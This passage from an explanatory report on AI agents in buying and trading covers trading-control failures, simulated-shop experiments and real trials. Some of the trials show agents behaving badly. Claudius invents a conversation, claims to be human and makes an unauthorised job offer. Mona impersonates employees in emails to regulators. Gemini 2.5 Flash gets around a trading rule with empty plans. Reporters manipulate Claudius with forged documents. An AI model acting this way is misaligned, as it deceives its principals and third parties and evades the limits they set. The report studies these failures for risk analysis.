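| Limit on the total | Only if set below the intended sale | Yes, if it blocked orders automatically | Yes, a $4bn limit would have cancelled the whole basket | Would have capped the loss |
| Kill switch | Only if someone had chosen to use it | Would have cut the loss sharply if used early | The trader's cancellation had this effect after 14 minutes | Could stop new offers, but not signed contracts |
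| Exchange trading halt | Helped to steady E-mini prices | Could have paused only the shares that moved most | Selling continued until the trader cancelled | No exchange was involved |

Limits on total trading or spending work best, because they can catch an error without anyone having predicted its type. Knight Capital's software sent millions of orders that each looked normal but added up to an absurdly large total.

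How much a kill switch limits losses depends on how soon someone uses it. If Knight's loss had grown evenly, stopping after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million. But Knight had given its engineers no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to fix the system while it was still trading.

### What supervisors have found since

The market access rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. According to the SEC (2013), the department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order-splitting system went wrong. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC had brought under the rule.

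Citigroup's controls had problems long before the mistaken basket. The Prudential Regulation Authority had criticised the controls repeatedly since 2018, and in 2020 the bank's internal auditors reported that nobody monitored how often traders overrode soft blocks. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders on another desk changed the maximum size limit on their quoting system about 985 times without the required approval, which they didn't know they needed.

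In May 2021, a single client order at Citigroup turned into more than a million smaller ones, at about 600 a second. Citigroup had earlier switched off some checks that another system already performed, but a software bug also disabled the control against duplicate orders and kept it from raising an alarm. Citigroup tested its systems one at a time, so it could miss faults that appeared only when orders passed between them.

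The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found that all had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran these checks on their own servers, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. Firms also released new algorithms gradually, starting with small trial trades.

Some firms tested their trading algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions, kept poor records or had not decided who was responsible for a control. At some, compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders. Firms that used another company's algorithms relied on the supplier to test them, and some did not properly understand how the supplier had developed them. In a later reply to an information request, the FCA said it had required two firms to give formal assurances of progress, known as attestations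 (*Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025).

Ten firms are a small sample, and the FCA started with their self-assessments, the kind of document that misled Knight, though it followed up with data requests and meetings. The result is encouraging evidence that basic limits exist, but weaker evidence that they would hold in a failure nobody had anticipated.

### How far the comparison carries

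Trading controls such as price bands and size limits check only numbers. A limit on order value below £72,000 would have caught the factory's order for 4,000 bearings, but it would not catch an agent that bought the right number of the wrong bearings at a normal price. To catch that mistake, the factory would have to compare the order with what its staff meant. Knight's software could not have misunderstood an instruction in this way or been misled by a sentence hidden in an invoice.

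Agents built on language models are also harder to test than earlier trading software. Knight could have found its fault in 2005 by running Power Peg once and seeing that it didn't stop. An agent may handle the same order correctly in fifty tests and wrongly in the next, so its developer can only estimate how often it fails.

The larger difference is that an exchange sees every order in its market and can pause them all, while a factory's agent may send purchase orders to dozens of suppliers that don't know about each other, with no intermediary able to halt them. Zillow is the closest of the four cases to this, and it still had thousands of homes to pay for after it decided to stop. A company can create checks like an exchange's by routing every order and payment through one system that enforces limits, but no market regulator requires this for ordinary purchasing.

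Judging agents by the failures of older programs may make agents look worse than they are in one respect. The program of May 2010 could not question an instruction to sell at any price. An agent might ask whether its principal meant that, and it could read emails like the 97 that nobody at Knight opened. Experiments need to test whether agents do these things reliably.

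## Experiments in simulated shops, markets and supply chains

In a simulated shop, an agent can make the same purchase thousands of times without spending real money. Researchers can change one detail, such as the order of the listings, and see whether the agent's choice changes. The most detailed experiments date from 2025 and mostly tested models that developers have since replaced. Several studies from 2026 check some of the results with other models.

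### Choosing from a page of products

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. The listings come from Amazon and cover eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The agent receives a screenshot of the page and puts one product in its cart.

Some tests had a single right answer. When the instruction set a budget, such as $25 for a fitness watch, Claude Sonnet 3.5 picked a wrong product in 4% of trials, and the other six models never did. With 50 trials for each of two products, a model that made no errors could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

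In other tests, the eight listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher star rating. The table shows how often five of the models failed to pick that listing.

| Model | Missed a 1% discount | Missed a 10% discount | Missed a rating 0.1 stars higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0% | 28.7% |
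| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |

Newer models generally did better, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 missed the higher rating in only 6.7% of trials, far less often than its successor. In some explanations, the models treated all eight products as the same. In others, they noted the cheaper product but chose one at what they called the standard price.

These failures cost the buyer little. Missing a 1% discount costs 1% of the price, so GPT-4.1's 9.3% failure rate costs an average of about nine cents per $100 spent. Sellers have more reason to worry, since a small price cut may not win them the sale.

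Position on the page had a larger effect. Allouah and colleagues generated 500 random layouts per category, varied the prices, ratings and review counts, and estimated how much each feature influenced the choice. A buyer who ignored position would choose each of eight identical products 12.5% of the time. The published estimates imply these shares instead:

| Model | Most favoured position | Share of choices | Least favoured position | Share of choices |
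|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, any other column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

The buyer loses nothing by choosing on position if the products are identical, but position also outweighed real differences. With Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 as the buyer, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could raise it by about 17%. The doubling is probably an extrapolation, because the team deliberately kept its price changes moderate.

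Neither telling the agent to ignore position nor replacing the web page with a plain list of product data reduced the effect of position much. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. If a company had tested its purchasing agent on the preview, the agent's choices would have changed after the update even though the company had changed nothing itself.

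Shops and sellers can use such preferences. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 20–43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%. The team also had a second AI system rewrite one product's description in each category, with instructions not to invent features. The rewrites raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points. Most had no clear effect, but the gain was large in a quarter of the model and category combinations, reaching 23.6 points for one phone cover.

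The standard instruction in these experiments was only to choose a good product for a typical person, so position and badges could matter a great deal. When instructed to prioritise price, the agents gave more weight to price and less to the badge, but position still had some effect.

Because models differ in which products they choose, many buyers using the same model can also reshape a market. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch in 45% of trials, and the other two models chose it in about 25%. Some stapler brands never sold. This is the correlated behaviour discussed earlier, though here each purchase may be sensible on its own.

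### Position effects in later studies

In a later poster with the same title, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues repeated the shop experiment with three newer models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. The effects of position on the page still differed between models.

Other 2026 experiments suggest that the effect of list order is often much smaller than in the original shop. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) tested models on lists of five hotels. On average, the models recommended the hotel listed last 3.7 percentage points less often than the one listed first. Order made almost no difference for most models, but with Gemini 2.0 Flash the first hotel had an advantage of about 26 points. The models recommended hotels but did not book them.

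*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) had an agent choose between two products in 14,976 trials. The agent chose the first option in 56.3% of trials, and in about 65% when the products differed little otherwise. When it saw images instead of text, its choice depended almost entirely on position. The study also measured how much extra an agent would pay for a product with a persuasive label. When two pairs of headphones were identical except that one cost 10% more, GPT-4o chose the more expensive pair only 1% of the time. But adding a claim of authority to one pair offset a price increase of almost 20%.

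People have position biases too, and two studies compare them with those of agents. *Does Rank Still Matter?*, by Wadi and Ma, compares 7,000 sessions with five language models to field data on human shoppers. The agents searched more widely than people did. Like people, they were less likely to inspect lower-ranked listings, but the drop was smaller. Listings in the middle fared worst, which was not the case with people. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most models also showed less position bias than the human participants when the order was random.

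A company can shuffle the listings before its agent sees them. Over many purchases, this spreads the advantage of being listed first fairly among sellers, but it doesn't improve any single purchase, because the agent may still pick a poor product that the shuffle put first. To gain from shuffling, the company would have to ask the agent several times, with the listings shuffled differently each time, and buy only what it chose consistently.

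### Taking the first offer

An agent that buys a service often has to contact sellers and ask for offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated this with agents on both sides. A customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with their agents, receives offers and pays. One simulated customer wants crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent can read restaurants' descriptions in the search results, but it has to ask their agents about prices and amenities.

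The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the researchers ran each experiment five times. A purchase had value to a customer only if it met all her requirements. For example, if she requires live music and a suitable meal is worth $22 to her, buying one for $10 leaves her $12 better off, but paying $9 at a restaurant without live music leaves her $9 worse off. The researchers added up these gains and losses across all customers.

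When the agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total. With ordinary keyword search, the commercial models did worse but still beat a strategy of always choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right menu, which suggests that asking about amenities helped. Qwen3-14b, a smaller open model, sometimes stopped before paying and sometimes bought far too much.

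All the models strongly favoured whichever offer arrived first, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time. The preference was weakest for GPT-4.1 in a market for contractors, where it took the first offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. The order of the search results had a much smaller effect, and barely affected the leading models in this experiment.

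Accepting the first of several equally good offers is reasonable and saves time, but an agent that does this habitually loses out when a better offer is on its way. Another test provides some evidence that this happens. When the researchers increased the number of search results from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, although more choice should not hurt a careful buyer. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what it could do.

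Bansal and colleagues suspect, but have not shown, that agents facing a long list contact more unsuitable businesses, receive a poor offer early and accept it. Most models contacted only a few businesses however long the list was. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results. A test that held back the first offer until the others had arrived would show whether agents choose badly because they accept too soon or because they judge offers poorly.

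If agents in real markets behaved this way, a supplier could win more business by answering within a second than by cutting its price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent almost no payments to businesses with misleading content in their descriptions, but in some tests weaker models sent all of their payments to such businesses.

### Bargaining against another agent

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had one agent try to buy a product as cheaply as possible while another tried to sell it at a profit. Both knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The experiment used 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses, and tested five buyer budgets for each, from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Each of nine models bargained against every model, including itself, so the full design contains 20,250 negotiations.

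The instructions told buyers to reject any deal above their budget and sellers to reject any price below cost. The agents sometimes agreed to such deals anyway:

| Model | Buyer exceeded its budget | Seller sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
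| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

GPT-4.1 never exceeded its budget in the mock shop, but it did so in about one in 46 of these negotiations. In the shop it had the budget and all the prices at once, whereas a negotiating agent has to keep to its limit through up to 30 rounds of argument from a seller who wants it to pay more. All the breaches occurred when the budget was below the retail price. o3 negotiated best overall but exceeded its budget more often than GPT-4o mini, so better bargaining did not guarantee that an agent kept to its budget.

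When budgets were generous, some buyer agents revealed how much they could spend, the seller raised its price to match, and the buyer paid more than the retail price. GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and the two DeepSeek models avoided this. A high price ceiling set in a mandate only as a safety limit can therefore become the seller's target price if the agent discloses it.

Buyers with large budgets also settled for smaller discounts. The gap between the best and worst average discount was almost nine percentage points. Part of that gap is due to the experiment's design, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price cannot make a valid purchase without a discount. Other negotiations made no progress, most often when a weaker buyer kept asking for reductions after the seller had named its final price.

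Zhu and colleagues then estimated what it costs to use a weaker agent. They compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal in every pairing, with DeepSeek-R1 on both sides as the baseline. A weaker model bargaining against DeepSeek-R1 paid 1.1% to 2.1% more as the buyer and received 6.9% to 14.1% less as the seller. The average price in these deals was about $1.4 million, so houses dominate the result, and it may not hold for cheaper goods. The wholesale costs were estimates by GPT-4o, not figures from dealers.

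### High prices without an agreement

If several sellers use pricing agents, the agents may settle on high prices even though nobody told them to cooperate. Suppose two suppliers make the same part for £10 and sell 1,000 a week between them. Customers buy from whichever is cheaper and split evenly if the prices match. At £14, each supplier sells 500 parts and makes a profit of £2,000 a week. If one cuts its price to £13, it sells all 1,000 and makes £3,000.

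The next week, the other supplier's software responds by charging £11. If both then stay at £11 for four weeks, each earns £500 a week. The supplier that cut its price makes £5,000 over the five weeks, compared with £10,000 if it had not. Software that tries to maximise profit over several weeks can learn from a few such episodes to stay at £14. The two programs can do this without exchanging messages or having any concept of an agreement, as long as each can see the other's price and react to it.

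Poor learning can produce the same outcome without any retaliation. A simple learning program tries different prices and records how much each one earns. If it tries £13 in a week when its rival happens to be trying £12, it sells nothing, records £13 as a bad price and stops trying it. If the rival's software makes the same mistake, both may stay at £14, even though either could now earn £3,000 by charging £13 for a week. Suppliers that buy the same pricing software are more likely to share the mistake.

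In a simulation, a researcher can investigate why prices stay high by forcing one program to cut its price. If the other program retaliates for a while and then returns to the high price, the threat of a price war is holding prices up. If it does not react, its learning probably stopped too soon. A competition authority can't easily run that test in a real market, and a search of the suppliers' emails would find no relevant evidence.

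Traders who know something the market does not can benefit from similar restraint. Suppose two funds know that a share priced at £10 is really worth £11, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price they both pay by 5p. If they compete, each does best to buy about 6,700 shares, which takes the price to £10.67 and earns each fund about £2,200. If both buy only 5,000, the price stops at £10.50 and each earns £2,500. Either could make about £2,800 by buying 7,500 while the other held back, so the arrangement lasts only if the funds trade repeatedly and each responds when the other buys more, or if neither discovers that buying more would increase its profit. Under this arrangement, sellers receive less and the market price stays further from the share's true value.

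Language models are trained on a great deal of text about price wars, so they don't have to discover any of this by trial and error. Bansal and colleagues cite *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, as one of the earlier experiments that demonstrated collusion.

The results of a collusion model depend on what its designers assume about the buyers. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) represents the shopping agent by a formula that adds up quality, price and position. It bases the position effect partly on the 2025 mock shop and gives it a weight of 1.30, while differences in quality and price span only about 0.15. Under the standard choice formula, the agent would choose a well-placed product over a clearly better one about three times in four. The 2026 hotel study found position effects of a few percentage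 points for most models, so a simulation built on its results could reach quite different conclusions about how much sellers gain from position.

### Trading agents tested on past prices

Developers usually test a trading agent with a backtest, which replays historical prices and calculates what the agent would have earned. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 185 studies and identified 80 systems that issued trades and were tested on how those trades performed. It counts how many of these systems reported four basic precautions.

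| Precaution | Systems reporting it, out of 80 | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on a later period than the one used for development | 50 | The agent may profit from information about the future |
| Including trading costs | 47 | Frequent trading looks more profitable than it is |
| Allowing for companies that later failed or left the market | 48 | The agent chooses only among survivors |
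| Stating when and at what price orders go through | 47 | The agent may buy at a price that was no longer available |

At most 47 of the 80 systems, and possibly none, are described in their published accounts as having all four precautions. A study may have taken a precaution without reporting it, so the survey is stronger evidence of poor reporting than of false results.

A simulation that omits trading costs can make a losing agent look profitable. Suppose an agent replaces its whole portfolio every day, and the sales and purchases together cost 0.1% of the portfolio's value. Over 250 trading days, these costs come to about 25% of the portfolio. An agent that appears to earn 20% a year before costs would lose money.

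Data leakage, in which a test gives the agent information it could not have had at the time, is especially difficult to prevent with language models. An agent tested only on 2023 prices may already associate certain companies with the large gains they made that year if its underlying model learned from text written up to the end of 2024. Withholding everything published later and separating the development and test periods do not remove that knowledge.

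The cleanest solution is to test the agent on dates after its training data end, but this leaves a short record. If an agent's daily return typically differs from the market's by one percentage point in either direction, chance alone produces a gap of around 11 points over six months, so an agent that beat the market by 8 points in that time might have been lucky. By the time the developer has several years of results, a newer model has usually replaced the one tested.

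Backtests are also limited, like the simplest shop experiments, because historical prices don't respond to what the agent does. A backtest can show a profit on a sale of 75,000 futures contracts without showing that the sale would have pushed the price down, as a sale of that size did in May 2010. It also can't show what happens when a thousand other investors use the same agent. Researchers can study both effects in simulated markets, where the agents' orders set the prices, but the results depend on how realistic the other traders are.

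### Orders that return a week later

A trial in the mock shop ends with a purchase, but an agent that manages stock has to deal with the consequences of its earlier orders, as do its suppliers. Business schools teach this with the beer game, in which players run a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each player sees only the orders from the next one down the chain, and small changes in customer demand can grow into large changes in orders to the factory.

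In a simple example, each business keeps one week's stock, assumes that next week's demand will equal this week's, and has been selling 100 cases a week. Customers then buy 110. The shop orders 120 cases, 110 to replace what it sold and 10 to raise its stock. The wholesaler's demand has risen by 20, so it orders 140. The distributor then orders 180 and the factory makes 260 by the same rule.

The next week, customers buy 110 again. The shop's stock is already at the right level, so it orders 110. The wholesaler sees orders fall from 120 to 110, so it orders only 100. The distributor orders 60, and the factory makes nothing. A lasting 10% increase in sales has made production rise by 160% and then stop.

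Every business in this chain understood its instructions, stayed within its limits and followed a sensible local rule. An agent that followed the same rule with perfect accuracy would do no better. It might do better if it recognised the pattern, or if the businesses shared their sales figures, which would show the factory that demand had risen by only 10 cases. A useful experiment must therefore measure both the whole chain's cost and how much its orders vary. The average cost can be low even if one run empties the warehouse, and steady orders are not a sign of success if the chain holds three months' stock.

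The repetition also makes unreliable agents harder to evaluate. If an agent responds to the same situation differently from day to day, the supplier mistakes the variation for a change in demand and passes it on. One good run therefore proves little, so researchers have to repeat the game many times and report the worst results along with the average.

A bank managing its payments during the day faces a related trade-off. Suppose it has $10 million available and an $8 million payment to make by evening, with a 10% chance that an urgent $5 million payment arrives at noon. If it pays the $8 million in the morning and the urgent payment arrives, it is $3 million short unless other money has come in. If it waits, it can make the urgent payment at noon, but it delays whoever is expecting the $8 million. An agent tested at one bank might learn that waiting is always safer. If every bank used that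 agent, they would all wait for each other, a problem that a simulation of a single bank would not show.

### From a simulated failure to a business risk

Simulations are good at finding causes. Allouah and colleagues moved a product at random and let everything else vary by chance, so they could attribute the change in sales to the product's position. The effects of position and popularity are harder to separate in real sales data, because shops usually put their most popular products at the top. Simulations also make it possible to compare models fairly, by testing each with the same products, budgets and opponents. A company choosing between two models could learn a lot by testing both on its own catalogue.

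The failure rates can't be applied directly to a business, because they depend on the mix of situations the researchers chose. In the bargaining experiment, three of the five budget levels were below the retail price, and all the breaches occurred at those three levels. If GPT-4.1's overall rate of 2.18% gives equal weight to every budget level, its rate at those three was about 3.6%. If it behaved the same way for a company that set such tight budgets for only one purchase in ten, the rate across all purchases would be about 0.4%.

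The cost depends even more on details that these simulations leave out. In the bargaining experiment, an agent that exceeds its budget completes the purchase. In a real company, the payment system might reject the purchase, or the supplier might agree to cancel it. A real buyer may also return to the same supplier every month and learn to avoid a bad one, whereas the agents in Bansal and colleagues' market did not have to learn from earlier purchases. None of the simulated shops includes a clerk who phones the factory to confirm an order for 4,000 bearings.

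## Trials and incidents outside the laboratory

In 2025 and 2026, several companies let agents run real shops or trade with real money. The sums were small, but customers could try tricks that no researcher had planned for, and people had to store the goods that agents ordered. Most accounts of these trials come from the companies that ran them, which chose what to report.

### A shop in the office lunchroom

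Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop that an AI agent ran for about a month in 2025 at the company's San Francisco office. The shop had a refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic set it up with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7. It was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and was warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

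Claudius decided what to stock, when to reorder and how to answer customers on the company's chat system. It could change checkout prices without asking anyone, so a bad price took effect at once. It had less power over purchases, because its email tool could not reach the outside world and every order went to Andon Labs, which was watching the experiment and played the part of the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

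After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost. It bought a large number to sell for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online in the US for $15, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time, it also told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up.

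Staff also talked Claudius into giving discounts. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, though one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers. On a can that costs $2 and sells for $3, that discount cuts the profit from $1 to 25 cents. Claudius agreed that this was a problem and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

At the end of March, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When an actual employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed for a while to be a person, and said it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and red tie. Anthropic could not explain what set off the episode. A firm that lets an agent end contracts by itself could lose a supplier through this kind of error.

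The shop lost money, and Anthropic said it would not hire Claudius to run one. The agent did find suppliers of unusual products quickly, and it refused requests for dangerous ones. Anthropic blamed many of the errors on missing tools and on training that makes Claude eager to help whoever is asking, which in a shop is usually a customer who wants a lower price.

### New models, new tools and a manager

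The shop did better in its second phase, described in Anthropic's follow-up report, also called *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could always see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect a customer's money before placing an order. As the business spread to New York and London, weeks with a loss largely disappeared, although the shop still could not reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

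Anthropic still gave Claudius no way to pay suppliers, so it had to check with a person before each purchase. On the autonomy scale described earlier, Claudius was observer-level for prices and approver-level for purchases. Its improved results are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if it could buy unsupervised.

Anthropic reported that one of the most helpful changes was requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

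A second agent, introduced as Claudius's chief executive, helped much less. It cut discounts by about 80% and halved the number of free items, but it also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. It refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. In one message it subtracted revenue of $2,649.20 from a target of $15,000 and got $12,287.25, about $64 too little. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many blind spots.

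Nobody can say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic altered the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months. Employees had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, so it would have given fewer discounts even if Anthropic had changed nothing.

Anthropic then wanted less friendly customers, so it gave both versions of the shop to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*. One reporter showed Claudius a forged document stating that the company's purpose included bringing joy to the newsroom. She also invented minutes of a board meeting that suspended all for-profit sales and the chief executive's power to approve decisions. Anthropic acknowledges that the reporters found creative ways to get goods for free.

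A spending limit would not have stopped some of the second phase's failures. An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The chief executive agent proposed a $260 contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with any difference from the market price settled in cash. Both agents were ready to proceed until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures.

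In another case, an employee reported shoplifting, and Claudius offered them a job as a security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's legal minimum. Accepting a job offer can create a contract, just as accepting a purchase order can, so a limit on payments would apply only after the commitment existed.

### A boutique and a café

In 2026, Andon Labs removed the check on purchases that Anthropic had kept. It took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and told an agent called Luna to open a store there and turn a profit, as SFist (2026) reports. Luna had the company's credit card and a limit of $100,000. In such Andon Labs businesses, according to Fortune (2026), a lead agent acts as chief executive, and other agents under it handle procurement, customer messages and logistics. People do the physical work, but Andon Labs says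 that none of them makes the decisions.

*On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Labs post in the name of Luna, an AI agent that runs a store, lists a bank account, procurement and inventory among the tools Luna controls. The store opened in April with no staff on duty because Luna had failed to schedule any. Luna also bought far more candles than the store needed, as reported in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

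People made the largest commitment, which was the shop's lease. The rent is $7,500 a month, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*, or $270,000 over the lease, 2.7 times Luna's spending limit. If the shop keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, it has to sell $18,750 a month to cover the rent. The Hustle reports that the store has struggled to make a profit. This is weak evidence about Luna's performance, since a person might have struggled with the same rent, and Andon Labs had no comparable store with a human manager. Its founders had not expected to make much money.

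Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff said they could not cook the eggs, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas eventually put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

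Each of these orders was cheap and would have passed a three-way match. The staff recognised the mistake because they knew the kitchen. In a warehouse that people visit only once a month, the eggs would have gone unnoticed until the next visit.

Andon Labs's AI-run café took in 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,660, in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. The headline somewhat overstates sales of around $330 a day before rent, wages and ingredients, and The Hustle reports that the café has struggled to make a profit. PYMNTS also reports that Mona, the AI agent, impersonated two employees in emails to the city's regulators. The emails involved no payment, but a regulator could have held the employees to statements they never made.

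### Six models with $10,000 each

In October 2025, the research company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each and let them trade without human intervention in a contest called Alpha Arena. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains the rules. The models could bet on the prices of six popular cryptocurrencies rising or falling by trading perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date that pay out according to an asset's price.

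Every two or three minutes, each model received prices, trading volumes, technical indicators and the state of its account. It got no news and no record of its earlier decisions. It could open, hold or close a position, but not add to it or reduce it. For each trade, it had to state its confidence and set a target price, a price at which to cut its losses and a condition that would invalidate the plan.

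Nof1 also allowed leverage, which lets a trader control a position much larger than the money it puts up. On 19 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an account worth about $10,260 and bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026 each, a position of about $67,000. Its exit price was 1.5% below the purchase price, and a fall to that level would have lost it around $1,030, a tenth of its account. The price rose instead, and Claude reviewed the position 443 times over nearly 16 hours without changing it. The software then sold automatically at the $111,000 target, for a gain of roughly $1,840 before fees.

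Just before that sale, Claude was up 23%. It finished the contest down 42%. ForkLog gives the final balances after a little over two weeks:

| Model | Final balance | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the six lost about $17,700 of their $60,000. On the morning of 20 October, Claude's gain was slightly larger than the winner's final gain.

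In early test runs before the contest, the models traded too often and took tiny profits that the fees wiped out. An exchange charges its fee on the whole position, so leverage raises the fee relative to the trader's own money. At an illustrative fee of 0.05% each way, opening and closing a $67,000 position costs $67. Ten such trades a day would use up about 6.5% of a $10,260 account.

Nof1 responded by requiring exit plans, encouraging fewer and larger positions, introducing leverage and telling the models to bet more when they were more confident. That last change looks unwise, because Nof1 itself found that the models' confidence scores appeared unrelated to how well they traded. Qwen3-Max's scores were routinely the highest and GPT-5's the lowest.

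The ranking is very weak evidence of skill. Suppose six traders with no skill each have a one-in-four chance of gaining 20% in two weeks of heavily leveraged trading. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 82%. The results in Alpha Arena were not independent because all six models traded the same coins in the same weeks, which makes the contest even less informative. A model that preferred to bet on rising prices, as Claude did, would look more skilled in a rising market than in a falling one. Asianet Newsable pointed out that all four losing models came from American companies. Picking two winners at random from the six would select both Chinese models one time in fifteen.

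The contest would have to be much longer to help separate skill from luck. If an account typically moves by 8% a day, even a model with the extraordinary skill to add an average of 1% a day would need about 256 days before that average exceeded twice its standard error, a common test for ruling out luck. Nof1 acknowledged that its sample was small and its season short, and it had seen the rankings change between runs. It planned a second season with an improved set-up and more statistical rigour.

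The trial is more useful as a record of the models' errors. When Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them in the opposite order, despite notes explaining it, and so mistook rising markets for falling ones. When the instructions used both "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing, some models hesitated to act. A company can reproduce faults like these in an afternoon and learn from them without 256 days of results.

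In one test version, Nof1 prohibited more than three "hold" decisions in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash got around this by filing a new trading plan that changed nothing of substance, then holding again. This followed the wording of the rule but defeated its purpose. An agent could similarly avoid a £5,000 approval threshold by splitting a £6,000 payment in two.

### A tip of 52 million tokens

In February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an AI agent he called Lobstar Wilde a cryptocurrency wallet containing $50,000, a Twitter account and access to trading services. He ran the agent on OpenClaw, software for operating personal AI agents. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash, he recalls telling the agent to be itself and have fun. He mentions no limit on what it could send or to whom.

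Strangers soon created a cryptocurrency in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the tokens and sending them with a mocking comment to people who begged for money online.

Then the agent's session crashed. A tool name had exceeded a 200-character limit, and the model's provider rejected every further request. OpenClaw normally saves important facts before it shortens a long conversation, but the crash did not trigger that step. Pash had to start a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old messages. This restored its habit of tipping beggars, but the agent did not learn that it already owned 52 million tokens.

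A man asked an AI agent for 4 solana (a cryptocurrency), worth about $320, to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 of tokens, checked its balance afterwards, mistook its whole balance for what it had just bought, and sent him all of it.

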